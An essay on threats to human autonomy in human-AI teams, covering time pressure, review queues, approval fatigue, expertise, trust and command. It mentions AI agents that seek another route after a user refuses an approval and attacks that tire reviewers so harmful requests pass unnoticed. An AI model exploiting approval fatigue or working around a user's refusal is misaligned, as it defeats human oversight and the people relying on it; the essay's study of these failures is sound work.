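# Threats to human autonomy in human-AI teams: time pressure, expertise, situation awareness, trust calibration, bias and command

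## What does it mean for a person in a human-AI team to keep their autonomy?

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to do a shared task. Doctors work in such teams with systems that recommend treatments, and military staff with systems that sort intelligence and propose plans. In most of these teams, a person holds the formal power to sign, approve, veto or take back the controls. Human autonomy is a person's ability to make their own decisions, for reasons they can assess, and to have those decisions take effect. A person can lose this ability while keeping the formal power. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists risks to human autonomy, alongside labour market effects, among the systemic risks from general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do a wide variety of tasks.

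Suppose an AI system reads a patient's chart and recommends a dose of a blood thinner to a hospital doctor on a night shift. She looks at the recommendation for ten seconds and signs it, and the pharmacy sends up the drug. Whether she made the decision herself depends on things that neither her signature nor the hospital's log shows. If she examined the patient an hour ago and already had a dose in mind, ten seconds is enough to check that the system's figure matches hers. But if this is her sixtieth recommendation of the night, she hasn't seen the kidney results, and she has never known the system to be wrong, then she has signed off on a conclusion she didn't reach.

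### Human autonomy and machine autonomy

*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) gives the account of autonomy that best fits the doctor. It defines autonomy as a person's effective capacity for self-governance, which has two conditions. The first is authenticity, meaning that the beliefs, values and reasons a person acts on are their own and not the product of manipulative or distorting outside influence. The second is agency, meaning that the person can act on those beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options.

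Prunkl drew the distinction because policy documents used "autonomy" for different concerns. Under some guidelines, AI systems should not deceive or manipulate people; under others, people should keep the power to decide. A rule against manipulating voters online doesn't give the passenger of a driverless car any authority over what the car does. The doctor could lose either kind of autonomy. Her authenticity suffers if the system's recommendation distorts what she believes about the patient, and she loses agency if she changes the dose and the ordering software changes it back.

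Prunkl points to a test of authenticity from the philosopher John Christman, under which a decision is a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. Somebody therefore has to ask people whether they endorse their decisions once they have had time to think, because observing their behaviour is not enough. For the doctor, this would mean reviewing the chart the next morning and asking whether she stands by the dose, and why. The test is demanding for a busy ward and probably unreliable, since people can find reasons afterwards for almost any decision they have made.

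The two conditions need some adjustment to fit a team at work, partly because knowledge falls under both. Prunkl treats adequate information as part of authenticity but lists the loss of competence to make decisions under agency. Competence is a large part of the problem for a doctor or an officer, so it should be treated separately. *Making autonomy an instrument* (Racine, Kusch and colleagues, 2021) gives some support for this. It describes autonomy as a composite of several abilities (voluntariness, information, self-control, deliberation, authenticity and enactment) and rejects the idea that any single criterion, such as rationality, defines it. The definition above therefore includes "on reasons they can assess" between the decision being one's own and the decision taking effect.

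Another problem is that Prunkl is writing about choices that matter to a person's own life, while the doctor is choosing for somebody else as part of her job. The hospital sets her aims and the medical profession sets her standards, and nobody would call her less autonomous for following either. To keep her autonomy, she has to judge for herself whether this dose meets those standards for this patient.

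Machine autonomy is different from human autonomy, and the shared word has caused a lot of confusion. It means how far a system acts without human direction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which an AI agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement. An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps with tools, without human direction at each step. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally. An agent that can rewrite files but stops to ask permission may have more agency and less autonomy than one that can do little and never asks. (This software "agency" has little in common with Prunkl's condition of the same name.) Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, objects to calling systems autonomous at all. He argues that their autonomy is always bounded, just as human rationality is.

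Prunkl argues in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI* that more autonomous AI systems don't inherently reduce human autonomy, although Floridi and Cowls warned in 2019 that they may undermine it. Prunkl considers each condition for human autonomy separately. On authenticity, an AI system can manipulate a person or help them notice a bias in their own thinking, depending on its design and use rather than on whether it runs unsupervised. On agency, a system threatens autonomy if it takes away freedoms and opportunities that matter. An automated loan refusal can do that to an applicant, but the harm comes from the refusal and its grounds, and would be no smaller if a clerk had issued it. Handing over a task doesn't in itself reduce a person's autonomy either, provided they do so voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to.

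This seems right, but it establishes less than a hospital or an army would want. Prunkl shows that machine autonomy need not reduce human autonomy in principle, and says openly that autonomous systems can still do harm. In a team that works against the clock, more machine autonomy will often mean fewer chances for a person to step in, so human autonomy may well shrink in practice. The argument also implies that a system with very little machine autonomy can threaten human autonomy, like the dosing system in the example, which does nothing until the doctor signs.

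### Loops and levels

Engineers, soldiers and lawyers mostly describe the person's position in terms of a loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the usual definitions. A human in the loop takes a direct part in the process, while a human on the loop oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself. If the human is off the loop, or out of it, the process has no human at all. In 2012, Human Rights Watch defined a human-in-the-loop weapon as a robot that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command.

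The doctor is in the loop because she must approve every drug before it leaves the pharmacy. A nurse who watches a screen while a pump adjusts a patient's insulin, and who can stop the pump, is on the loop. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) calls these participatory and supervisory oversight, and argues that the choice between them should depend on both the risks of the task and what the technology can reliably do. DiNapoli worries that once we have placed a human in or on the loop, we too easily feel assured that there is enough human involvement and that somebody is accountable. He grants that the image of a loop helps with simpler, linear systems. But a doctor reviewing her sixtieth recommendation is still in the loop, even though she may no longer be checking each one carefully.

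A finer scale has been around for decades. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out ten levels of automation for decisions, building on a scale that Sheridan and Verplank had published in 1978. A level of automation is how much of a task the system does instead of the person. In slightly simplified wording, the levels run as follows:

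1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
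9. It acts, and informs the person only if the computer's own rules call for it.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Most arguments about human control concern levels 5, 6 and 7. At level 5 the system acts only if the doctor approves, so if she is called away, the patient gets no drug. At level 6 the system orders the dose unless she objects within a set time, say a minute. To stop a wrong dose, she has to notice the recommendation, see what is wrong with it and object before the minute is up. At level 7 the system places the order first and then tells her. She can still correct it, which helps a good deal if a nurse has yet to give the drug but very little if the patient has already swallowed it.

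Parasuraman and his co-authors also divided tasks into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function can have its own level of automation. The doctor's hospital may describe her system as level 5 because she approves each order, but that level describes only the decision. The system may already have done nearly all of the gathering and analysis, and chosen which lab values appear on her screen, in which case she controls only what those earlier steps left open.

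Many specialists dislike the levels. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) records their main complaints, which are that such scales lack a scientific basis or practical use, assume a fixed division of labour, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Two defenders it cites, Kaber and Endsley, reply that the levels give a precise meaning to loose words like "semi-autonomous", that researchers can use them to measure effects on workload and performance, and that a level can change during a task.

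The scale leaves out who changes the level. In adaptive automation the system does, while in adaptable automation the human operator does and so stays in charge of how much to hand over. Two teams may therefore both run at level 6 even though the person chose that level in only one of them. The US Air Force has fitted fighter aircraft with an adaptive system that takes over the flight controls when it detects that the plane is about to hit the ground. The National Academies credit it with saving several lives but warn that it may make pilots complacent. The few studies that compare the two approaches generally favour adaptable automation for workload, task performance and users' preference, but an operator can become too busy to change the setting.

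### Meaningful human control

Some people prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", partly because they are dissatisfied with loops and levels. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and a year later it was central to United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it a theoretical basis in 2018, drawing on an older theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person controls an action in the relevant sense if the process that led to it responds to reasons, especially strong ones, and is the person's own.

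For the first of these, the question is whether the doctor would have refused to sign if the chart had contained a strong reason against the dose, such as failing kidneys. If she would have signed anyway, she wasn't responding to reasons when she approved the dose, even if it happened to be correct.

Governments and scholars still have no agreed definition of meaningful human control, and Liu and Xu note that the United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous. Liu and Xu define it as the ability to make informed choices in time to influence an AI system and so bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, now or later. They take this wording from Boardman and Butcher's 2019 work for a NATO research team.

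The defence specialists Balis and O'Neill argue in *Trust in AI* that insisting on meaningful human control is no longer an adequate response, given how widespread AI has become and how fast it advances. They are discussing AI in a broad range of command work, well beyond the "killer robots" of public debate, and they say that more human oversight of the technology will not prevent misuse. This is a strong objection to the phrase as a slogan, but a weaker one to a list of conditions that somebody could check in a given team. A later NATO task group kept the concept but widened it. GovConExec reports that the group concluded meaningful human control is part of a complex system of people and technology, and needs attention over the whole life of that system.

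Meaningful human control overlaps with human autonomy, but an organisation can have the first while the individual loses the second. If a hospital's medical board sets the dosing rules, tests the system and can withdraw it, the board may have real control over what the system does. The doctor on the night shift may still approve its doses without judging them herself. For the doctor to be the one deciding, the conditions have to hold for her.

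Boardman and Butcher proposed six dimensions of control that can serve as such conditions. They found levels of automation too simple for judging control, because a level describes how a person and a machine split the work, while control depends on several things that can vary separately. The first dimension is freedom of choice, which means the doctor could realistically say no. The second is the ability to affect the system, so that when she changes the dose, the change goes through. The third is enough time to decide and to act on the decision. The other three concern what she knows. She needs to understand the situation, here the patient's condition tonight. She needs to understand the system at least roughly, including what data it uses and where it tends to fail. She also needs to be able to predict what the system will do next if she does nothing.

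They pay particular attention to freedom of choice, which they say can shrink in four ways. It is easiest to see them on the ward:

- **Direct:** the software offers one dose and a button to accept it, with no field for another.
- **Indirect:** every option is open, but the screen shows only the facts that favour one of them.
- **Cultural:** the hospital expects staff to follow the system, and a doctor who departs from it has to explain herself while a doctor who agrees does not.
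- **Workload:** she is free to look further in every sense except that forty other patients are waiting.

A technical description of the system would include only the direct kind. Its level of automation would not reflect any of the other three, which is a fair argument for looking beyond such levels, even if one agrees with Kaber and Endsley about using them in design.

### Six threats

Each dimension is a condition of control, so lacking one threatens autonomy. The four threats are therefore lack of time, expertise, situation awareness and command. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what comes next. Command means the power to make the system comply.

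Two more threats, poorly calibrated trust and bias, have to come from psychology, because Boardman and Butcher's dimensions describe what a person must have. A doctor could have all of it, with an hour to spare, a full chart, a good grasp of the system and a working override, and still accept the recommendation because the system has always been right before. Trust is her attitude that the system will help her reach her goal under uncertainty, and reliance is whether she then follows, checks or rejects its output. Trust that doesn't match what the system can do in the case at hand leads her to rely on it too much or too little. She might also check the chart carefully but, having already seen the system's figure, notice what fits it and overlook what doesn't. Psychologists call one form of this automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's suggestion over contrary evidence or to miss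 what the system does not report. Prunkl mentions that it could reinforce people's tendency to adapt their preferences to the options a system shows them. Philosophical accounts of autonomy therefore allow for this threat, but experiments are needed to measure how large it is.

| Threat | On the ward | Condition of autonomy it removes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The dose goes out before the doctor can weigh it | A chance to deliberate before the decision takes effect | Dimension: time |
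| Expertise | She cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one | Reasons she can assess | Dimensions: understanding and predicting the system |
| Situation awareness | She doesn't know that the patient's kidneys have failed since yesterday | Knowledge of the facts the decision is about | Dimension: understanding the situation |
| Trust | She accepts or rejects the advice whatever its quality in this case | Her own judgement of when to rely on the system | Psychology |
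| Bias | She reads the chart in the light of the system's figure | A judgement that is her own | Psychology |
| Command | She changes the dose and the software sends the original | A decision that takes effect | Dimension: ability to affect the system |

The dimensions don't match the threats exactly. Freedom of choice has no row of its own because its four forms are spread across the table. Workload acts mostly through time pressure. Indirect narrowing closely resembles bias, and a culture of compliance pushes people to rely on a system whether or not they trust it. A screen with a single button is a mild failure of command, since the doctor can't put a different decision into effect. The expertise row also covers more than the dimensions behind it. Boardman and Butcher ask that the person understand the system, but a doctor who understood the software perfectly and had forgotten her pharmacology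 would be no better able to judge the dose.

The rows also affect one another. A doctor who has stopped working out doses has less to check the system against, and so more reason to trust it. A doctor who has lost track of the patient's condition will not think to use a working override. Time pressure makes nearly all of this worse, because reading the chart, questioning the dose and correcting the order all take time.

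## What happens when there is too little time to decide?

Every decision uses up time in four places. A person has to notice that there is something to decide, understand it, choose, and act on the choice. Suppose the doctor takes 15 seconds to notice a new recommendation on her screen, 90 seconds to read the chart, 20 seconds to settle on a dose and 10 seconds to enter it, which comes to 135 seconds. If the software sends its own dose to the pharmacy after 60 seconds, the decision is no longer hers, although she is competent, willing and sitting in front of the screen. Lack of time threatens her autonomy whenever

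time available < time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act

All of these quantities can change. The doctor needs far less time to understand a recommendation if she already knows the patient, and the hospital can often adjust the time available by changing a setting.

People who run short of time usually still make a decision, but with less understanding of the situation. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews the psychology behind this. In one family of models, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then chooses. Time pressure may lower the threshold, so the person chooses sooner and on less evidence. Attention also narrows to the most obvious cues, and on the doctor's screen the most obvious cue is the dose the system has already filled in.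 The review adds that experts often develop shortcuts that work well under pressure, so a minute can be enough for a consultant but far too little for a junior doctor.

### Deadlines, veto windows and queues

In some emergencies, such as when a patient is bleeding or a missile is on its way, no change to the software will give people more time to decide. Doing nothing also has risks, so a person may reasonably act on a recommendation they only half understand.

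With a veto window, someone chose the deadline, and silence counts as consent. Suppose the doctor looks at her screen once every ten minutes, the window lasts five minutes, and she needs two minutes to deal with a recommendation after noticing it. She can stop a wrong dose only if she looks within the first three minutes, so she has time to decide on about three recommendations in ten. Recommendations she considered and accepted look the same in the log as those she never saw.

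Too many cases can leave a reviewer without enough time to decide, even when no single case has a deadline. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time needed to review one output properly, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose a reviewer gets 40 approval requests an hour and each takes 3 minutes to check. Each hour then brings 120 minutes of work. She can check 20 requests properly and approve the other 20 unchecked, check all 40 for a minute and a half each, or spend 3 minutes on each and let the queue grow by 20 an hour. With the third option, 160 requests are waiting after an eight-hour shift, which is another full shift's work.

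These responses affect her autonomy differently. If she checks half, she decides half, and everyone can see which half. With the long queue, her decisions are her own but come too late for many purposes. Halving the time looks best in the records because her name is on all 40, but if the evidence takes 3 minutes to read, she may not have decided any of them on reasons she could assess. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners that gives some idea of what to expect. After a promotion, examiners get fewer hours per application. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

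Hiring a second reviewer doesn't quite solve the problem, since nobody reads carefully for sixty minutes in every hour. At 45 usable minutes each, the team needs three people. It also needs spare capacity, because delays grow quickly as a reviewer nears her limit. In the simplest textbook queue, where requests arrive at random and checking times vary around an average of 3 minutes, a reviewer can handle up to 20 requests an hour. If she gets 15 an hour, she clears each one an average of 12 minutes after it arrives. That average rises to 30 minutes at 18 requests an hour and to an hour at 19.

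AI can lengthen a queue even when it shortens the average task, as *Queue & AI* (2026) shows with a mathematical model of such workflows. Most AI-assisted tasks take little human time, but a few failures go unnoticed at first and later need long repairs, and waiting times depend heavily on these rare long jobs. For example, if five tasks an hour arrive at random and each takes exactly 10 minutes by hand, the average wait is 25 minutes. If, with AI, 95% of tasks take 2 minutes and 5% take 100 minutes, the average task time falls to 6.9 minutes, but the average wait rises to about 49 minutes.

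The model also implies that when reviewers are busy, the best policy for the workflow is to check less, because each minute spent on one draft delays every draft behind it. Reviewers should let more low- and medium-risk drafts through unread and spend less effort even on some risky ones. A reviewer who skims when the queue is crowded may therefore be responding sensibly, and telling her to be more careful won't help much.

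### What the experiments show

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) ran one of the clearer tests in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Online participants used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw a clock counting down a recommended 60 seconds per alien, although they could run over. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that a participant followed.

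In the larger experiment, with 316 people, each participant worked either with the clock throughout or without it. The averages for the main groups were:

| Group | Accuracy without clock | Accuracy with clock | Seconds per puzzle without clock | Seconds per puzzle with clock | Over-reliance without clock | Over-reliance with clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
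| AI advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| AI advice shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Time pressure lowered accuracy by 15 points among people without AI, but by only 3 points among people who saw the AI's advice first. It also raised the share of flawed recommendations that this second group followed, from 41% to 59%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would miss this and conclude that the AI had solved the problem of time pressure. Accuracy fell so little because most recommendations were good and half of the flawed ones still earned half marks. The same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy much more under a stricter scoring rule or with a less accurate system.

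The smaller experiment, with 159 people, gave a less clear result. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without time pressure, and over-reliance on advice shown first rose only from 0.51 to 0.56 under pressure, which could easily be chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that once people had worked under time pressure, they kept their fast habits after it was removed. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a quiet hour after a rush won't by itself bring back careful checking. That is far from certain, since the participants were crowdworkers solving puzzles with all the information on the screen.

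Later experiments have mostly also found that people rely more on AI under time pressure, though the effects are small. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far people shifted from their own estimate towards the AI's, from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it). The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people judged whether two faces matched, saw a face recognition system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on 17.7% of trials under high time pressure and 14.8% under low. Accuracy also improved, because the system was good.

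*Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies, including one by Swaroop and colleagues, as robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. "Robust" seems a little strong, because Cao and colleagues, whose work Swaroop and colleagues discuss, found that giving people less time to revise an answer they had already formed usually made them rely on the AI less. Hurried people may take the first answer they have, whether it came from the AI or they worked it out themselves. The pathology and face-matching results don't fit this explanation very well, since they compare a person's own answer with a later one and still find more movement towards the AI under time pressure. The timing of the pressure and the part of the decision it affects probably matter as much as its severity.

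Time pressure also weakens the judgement people need to check the system's answers. *The PERFORM Study* tested trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology, who answered 73.2% of questions correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under time limits. Language models dropped from 76.9% to 67.5%. A trainee who defers more to the system when rushed may be right to do so on average, but she is also less able to catch its mistakes.

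In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) varied how quickly an AI advised people who were under time pressure. Seventeen people watched a virtual landscape from a drone in poor light and had two and a half seconds to say whether each object was a target. The AI gave its view by colouring a marker on the object. In some blocks the colour appeared at once and was right 78% of the time. In others it appeared after roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. When the AI was right, people scored 87.1% with the fast version and 90.3% with the slow one. When it was wrong, they scored 50.2% with the fast version and 61.1% with the slow one.

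Baker and colleagues conclude that fast advice produces "blind compliance", while a delay lets people form their own impression first. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because the slower AI was also more accurate. Some people may also have pressed the button before the slow marker changed colour, and so never seen its wrong advice. The paper reports that teams of eight reached 74% when the fast AI was wrong and 100% when the slow one was, but the researchers simulated these teams by combining the seventeen participants' answers on a computer afterwards. The result does illustrate the danger that eight people misled by the same instant cue will make the same mistake, which adding people doesn't correct.

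### Code review at one company

The best evidence from a workplace comes from software development. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague usually reads before it is merged into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

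The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

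This is the queue example on a large scale. The company let some pull requests through without human review and, judging by the comments, paid less attention to many of the rest. Pull requests carrying the company's "created by AI" label were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month, and they took about 20% longer from first review to merge, so the decline was not caused by reviewers being more lenient with AI-written code. By the end, around 90% of all pull requests carried that label, and the time pressure affected reviews of labelled and unlabelled code alike.

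Quality didn't visibly drop. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but are careful not to claim more. A steady merge rate is weak evidence once the check before merging has become more lenient. The rate of reversals is better evidence, but it misses undiscovered defects and code that works now but will be hard to maintain later. The changes labelled as AI-written may also have been safer ones.

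Even if code quality did hold up, no human other than the author decided to accept about a third of the changes. The company may have been right to give up another person's judgment on those changes, but its measure of success, merged pull requests, couldn't show managers that they were doing so.

It is unclear how typical the company is, since it had unlimited AI budgets and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that humans reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Review of other pull requests held steady at about 80%. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with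 AI closed without explicit review.

### Approval fatigue

AI agents bring the same problem to individual users. Many agents ask for approval before they change a file or run a command, so the user has to supervise the agent while trying to get a job done with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the approval fatigue that tends to follow, in which people approve prompt after prompt to keep the work moving and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

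Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipped the review when a deadline was close. When a user refuses a request, agents look for another way to do the task, which can lead to another prompt. The paper also warns about designs that learn from a user's past approvals which actions to allow in future. If a user approved actions because she was tired, such a system will treat those approvals as her preferences and ask her even less often.

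Others switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed every action without prompting, a setting popularly called "YOLO mode" (short for "you only live once"). The alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. Looking at the prompt for longer wouldn't have helped those users, who needed time to open the file and read it.

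According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of per-action approval. Google DeepMind has also anticipated attacks that deliberately tire users out so that a harmful request gets through among harmless ones.

### Two military cases

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and so would have threatened the battery itself. In its 2004 accident summary, Britain's Ministry of Defence said the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and judged that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. Ten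 days after the Tornado was shot down, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

Time pressure was only one of the causes. The Tornado's identification signal didn't get through, the battery had poor communications with other units, and the US Defense Science Board noted in 2005 that the army had trained operators to trust a largely automatic system. More time would have helped the battery's crew only if they could have used it to learn more, but with another minute they might have identified the aircraft from its flight path.

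The dispute over Israeli targeting in Gaza concerns the number of targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system they said had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

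Both accounts could be partly true, since a directive may require an examination that analysts under pressure don't carry out. Neither the officers' testimony nor a directive can establish an average review time. Only records of how long analysts spent on each case and what they opened could settle the question, and outsiders don't have them.

### How to detect it

Organisations with ordinary software logs can compare the time a reviewer spends on each decision with a measured minimum. A hospital could set that minimum by timing several experienced doctors as they properly check a sample of recommendations, with no queue behind them. If nobody can read the relevant parts of a chart in under 40 seconds, a run of ten-second approvals needs an explanation. There may be a good one, such as the doctor having just seen the patient, so the hospital should ask the doctor about the approvals rather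 than issue a reprimand. A long time on screen is weak evidence of a careful check, because people leave windows open while they do something else.

If a reviewer approves a case without opening the evidence, such as the kidney results, the approval is suspicious however long it took. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking several signs together, including the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time per item, and how often reviewers override the system or escalate a case. It also proposes inserting known errors among the cases to see whether reviewers catch them. Queue length alone can mislead, because the easiest way to shorten a queue is to approve cases without reading them. If the queue shrinks while approvals per hour rise and overrides fall towards zero, the team is probably approving cases without judging them. Physiological measures of workload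 can also help, but they belong with the broader problem of measuring a person's part in decisions.

### How to reduce it, and at what cost

An organisation can set a limit on review load in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a maximum per reviewer for each level of risk, above which the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or get more reviewers. At 3 minutes a check and 45 usable minutes an hour, the limit in the earlier example would be 15 requests an hour, and the other 25 would have to wait or go to somebody else. This would reduce output or increase wage costs. Organisations may therefore be tempted to declare that a check takes 1 minute, which would raise the limit to 45 requests an hour even though the checks would take just as long.

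Ranking requests by stakes saves time on routine work. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations with agents, lets an agent edit files in the user's project folders without asking. The agent has to ask before it writes elsewhere in the user's home folder, where a change could alter its own permissions, and before it submits a computing job. This division seems sensible, but someone has to rate the stakes before anyone has looked at the case, and a dangerous action with a low rating goes through without review. The time saved can also be too little. If half of the 40 requests pass automatically and the other 20 are hard ones that take 5 minutes each, the reviewer still has 100 minutes of work an hour.

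Another option is to make the decision before time is short. Neerincx and colleagues recommend "plays", a term from sport for patterns of action that a team agrees on and rehearses beforehand. A user can also review an agent's whole plan before it starts, instead of reviewing forty separate steps. This gives the person time to think, but they have to imagine what will happen, and the agent may encounter something nobody planned for.

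When nobody answers in time, the system needs a default. For the doctor's dosing system, a cautious default would be to hold the order and call another doctor, which turns the veto window back into a request for approval. But a patient who needs a blood thinner may develop a clot while the order waits. For a Patriot crew facing a real missile, not firing could be fatal. A default is therefore safe only for a particular action in a particular setting, and it is much less useful if people can't reverse the action afterwards.

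Finally, designers can slow the system down, or hold back its advice until the person has answered. Among the people in Swaroop and colleagues' study who tended to over-rely, showing the advice afterwards was associated with an increase in accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%. For the others, it mostly added time. This analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it suggests delaying advice only for the people and cases that benefit.

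More time does not by itself stop people from deferring to an AI that is wrong. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who had more to lose deliberated for longer and, if anything, deferred more often to the AI when it was wrong. The extra time would have helped them little if they had no better way to judge the recommendation.

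## What must a person know to judge an AI's work, and does using AI erode that knowledge?

Even with unlimited time, the doctor can approve a wrong dose if she can't tell that it is wrong. To judge a recommendation, she needs domain knowledge, which is knowing enough about drugs and patients to tell whether an answer is right, and system knowledge, which is knowing when this particular AI tends to fail.

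Knowledge of the work and knowledge of the AI system are separate, and a person can have only one of them. Suppose a consultant has prescribed blood thinners for twenty years but doesn't know that the dosing system takes each patient's weight from their last admission. She would notice a dose that is too high for anybody. She would probably miss an ordinary-looking dose based on an old weight that is now wrong by 20 kilograms, because she has no reason to check the weight. The engineer who maintains the software knows that it uses old weights and that it does badly when a patient's kidneys have worsened since yesterday. He can point out which recommendations deserve a second look, but he couldn't say what the right dose would be.

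System knowledge is especially useful when there isn't time to check everything. Suppose a reviewer gets 40 requests an hour, has time to check 20, and 4 of the 40 are wrong. If she picks 20 at random, she will check 2 of the wrong ones on average. If she knows where the system fails and starts there, she may check all 4, though she still needs domain knowledge to see what is wrong with them.

People can learn about an AI system by watching it fail. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents built on language models. The players at first knew the agents only by nicknames, and could mute an agent to stop it answering for the team. One team asked to mute an agent immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question whose answer was Christ. Eight of the nine teams scored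 more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, and they captured 79% of the points that perfect foresight would have gained. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than they should have, often after an agent had already lost the team points. If a hospital learned about its dosing system this way, patients would be harmed in the process.

### When checking is easier than producing

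An AI's work is easy to check when it comes with something a person can test, such as a quotation with a page number or a program she can run on a case whose answer she knows. Checking an answer can be much faster than finding it. For example, most people take a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but they can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633 in a minute with a pencil.

Checking an AI's work is about as hard as doing the work when the checker has to confirm that nothing is missing. If an AI marks a spot on an X-ray, a radiologist can go straight to it. If the AI labels the X-ray clear, she has to read the whole image, as she would have done without the AI. Similarly, the only way to find out what a summary of a long document left out is to read the document.

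A non-expert can verify a lot. A nurse who couldn't choose a drug dose could check that the system has the right patient and today's weight. Somebody with no legal training can check whether a case cited in an AI's legal memo exists and contains the words the memo quotes. Non-experts can also redo arithmetic, compare two answers for contradictions and see whether the output does what they asked for. They generally can't tell whether the method suited the problem or whether something important is missing.

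People risk falling back on signs of quality that are easy to see. Gor and colleagues found that players' trust depended on surface similarity and the presence of quotes, while coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question were better predictors of a correct answer. But players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Designers can therefore make some hard checks easier by having the AI show which facts it used, provided people look them up.

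### Who follows bad advice?

General experience with AI is a poor substitute for either kind of knowledge. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience.

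People with the least AI background had an estimated 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. On their account, beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

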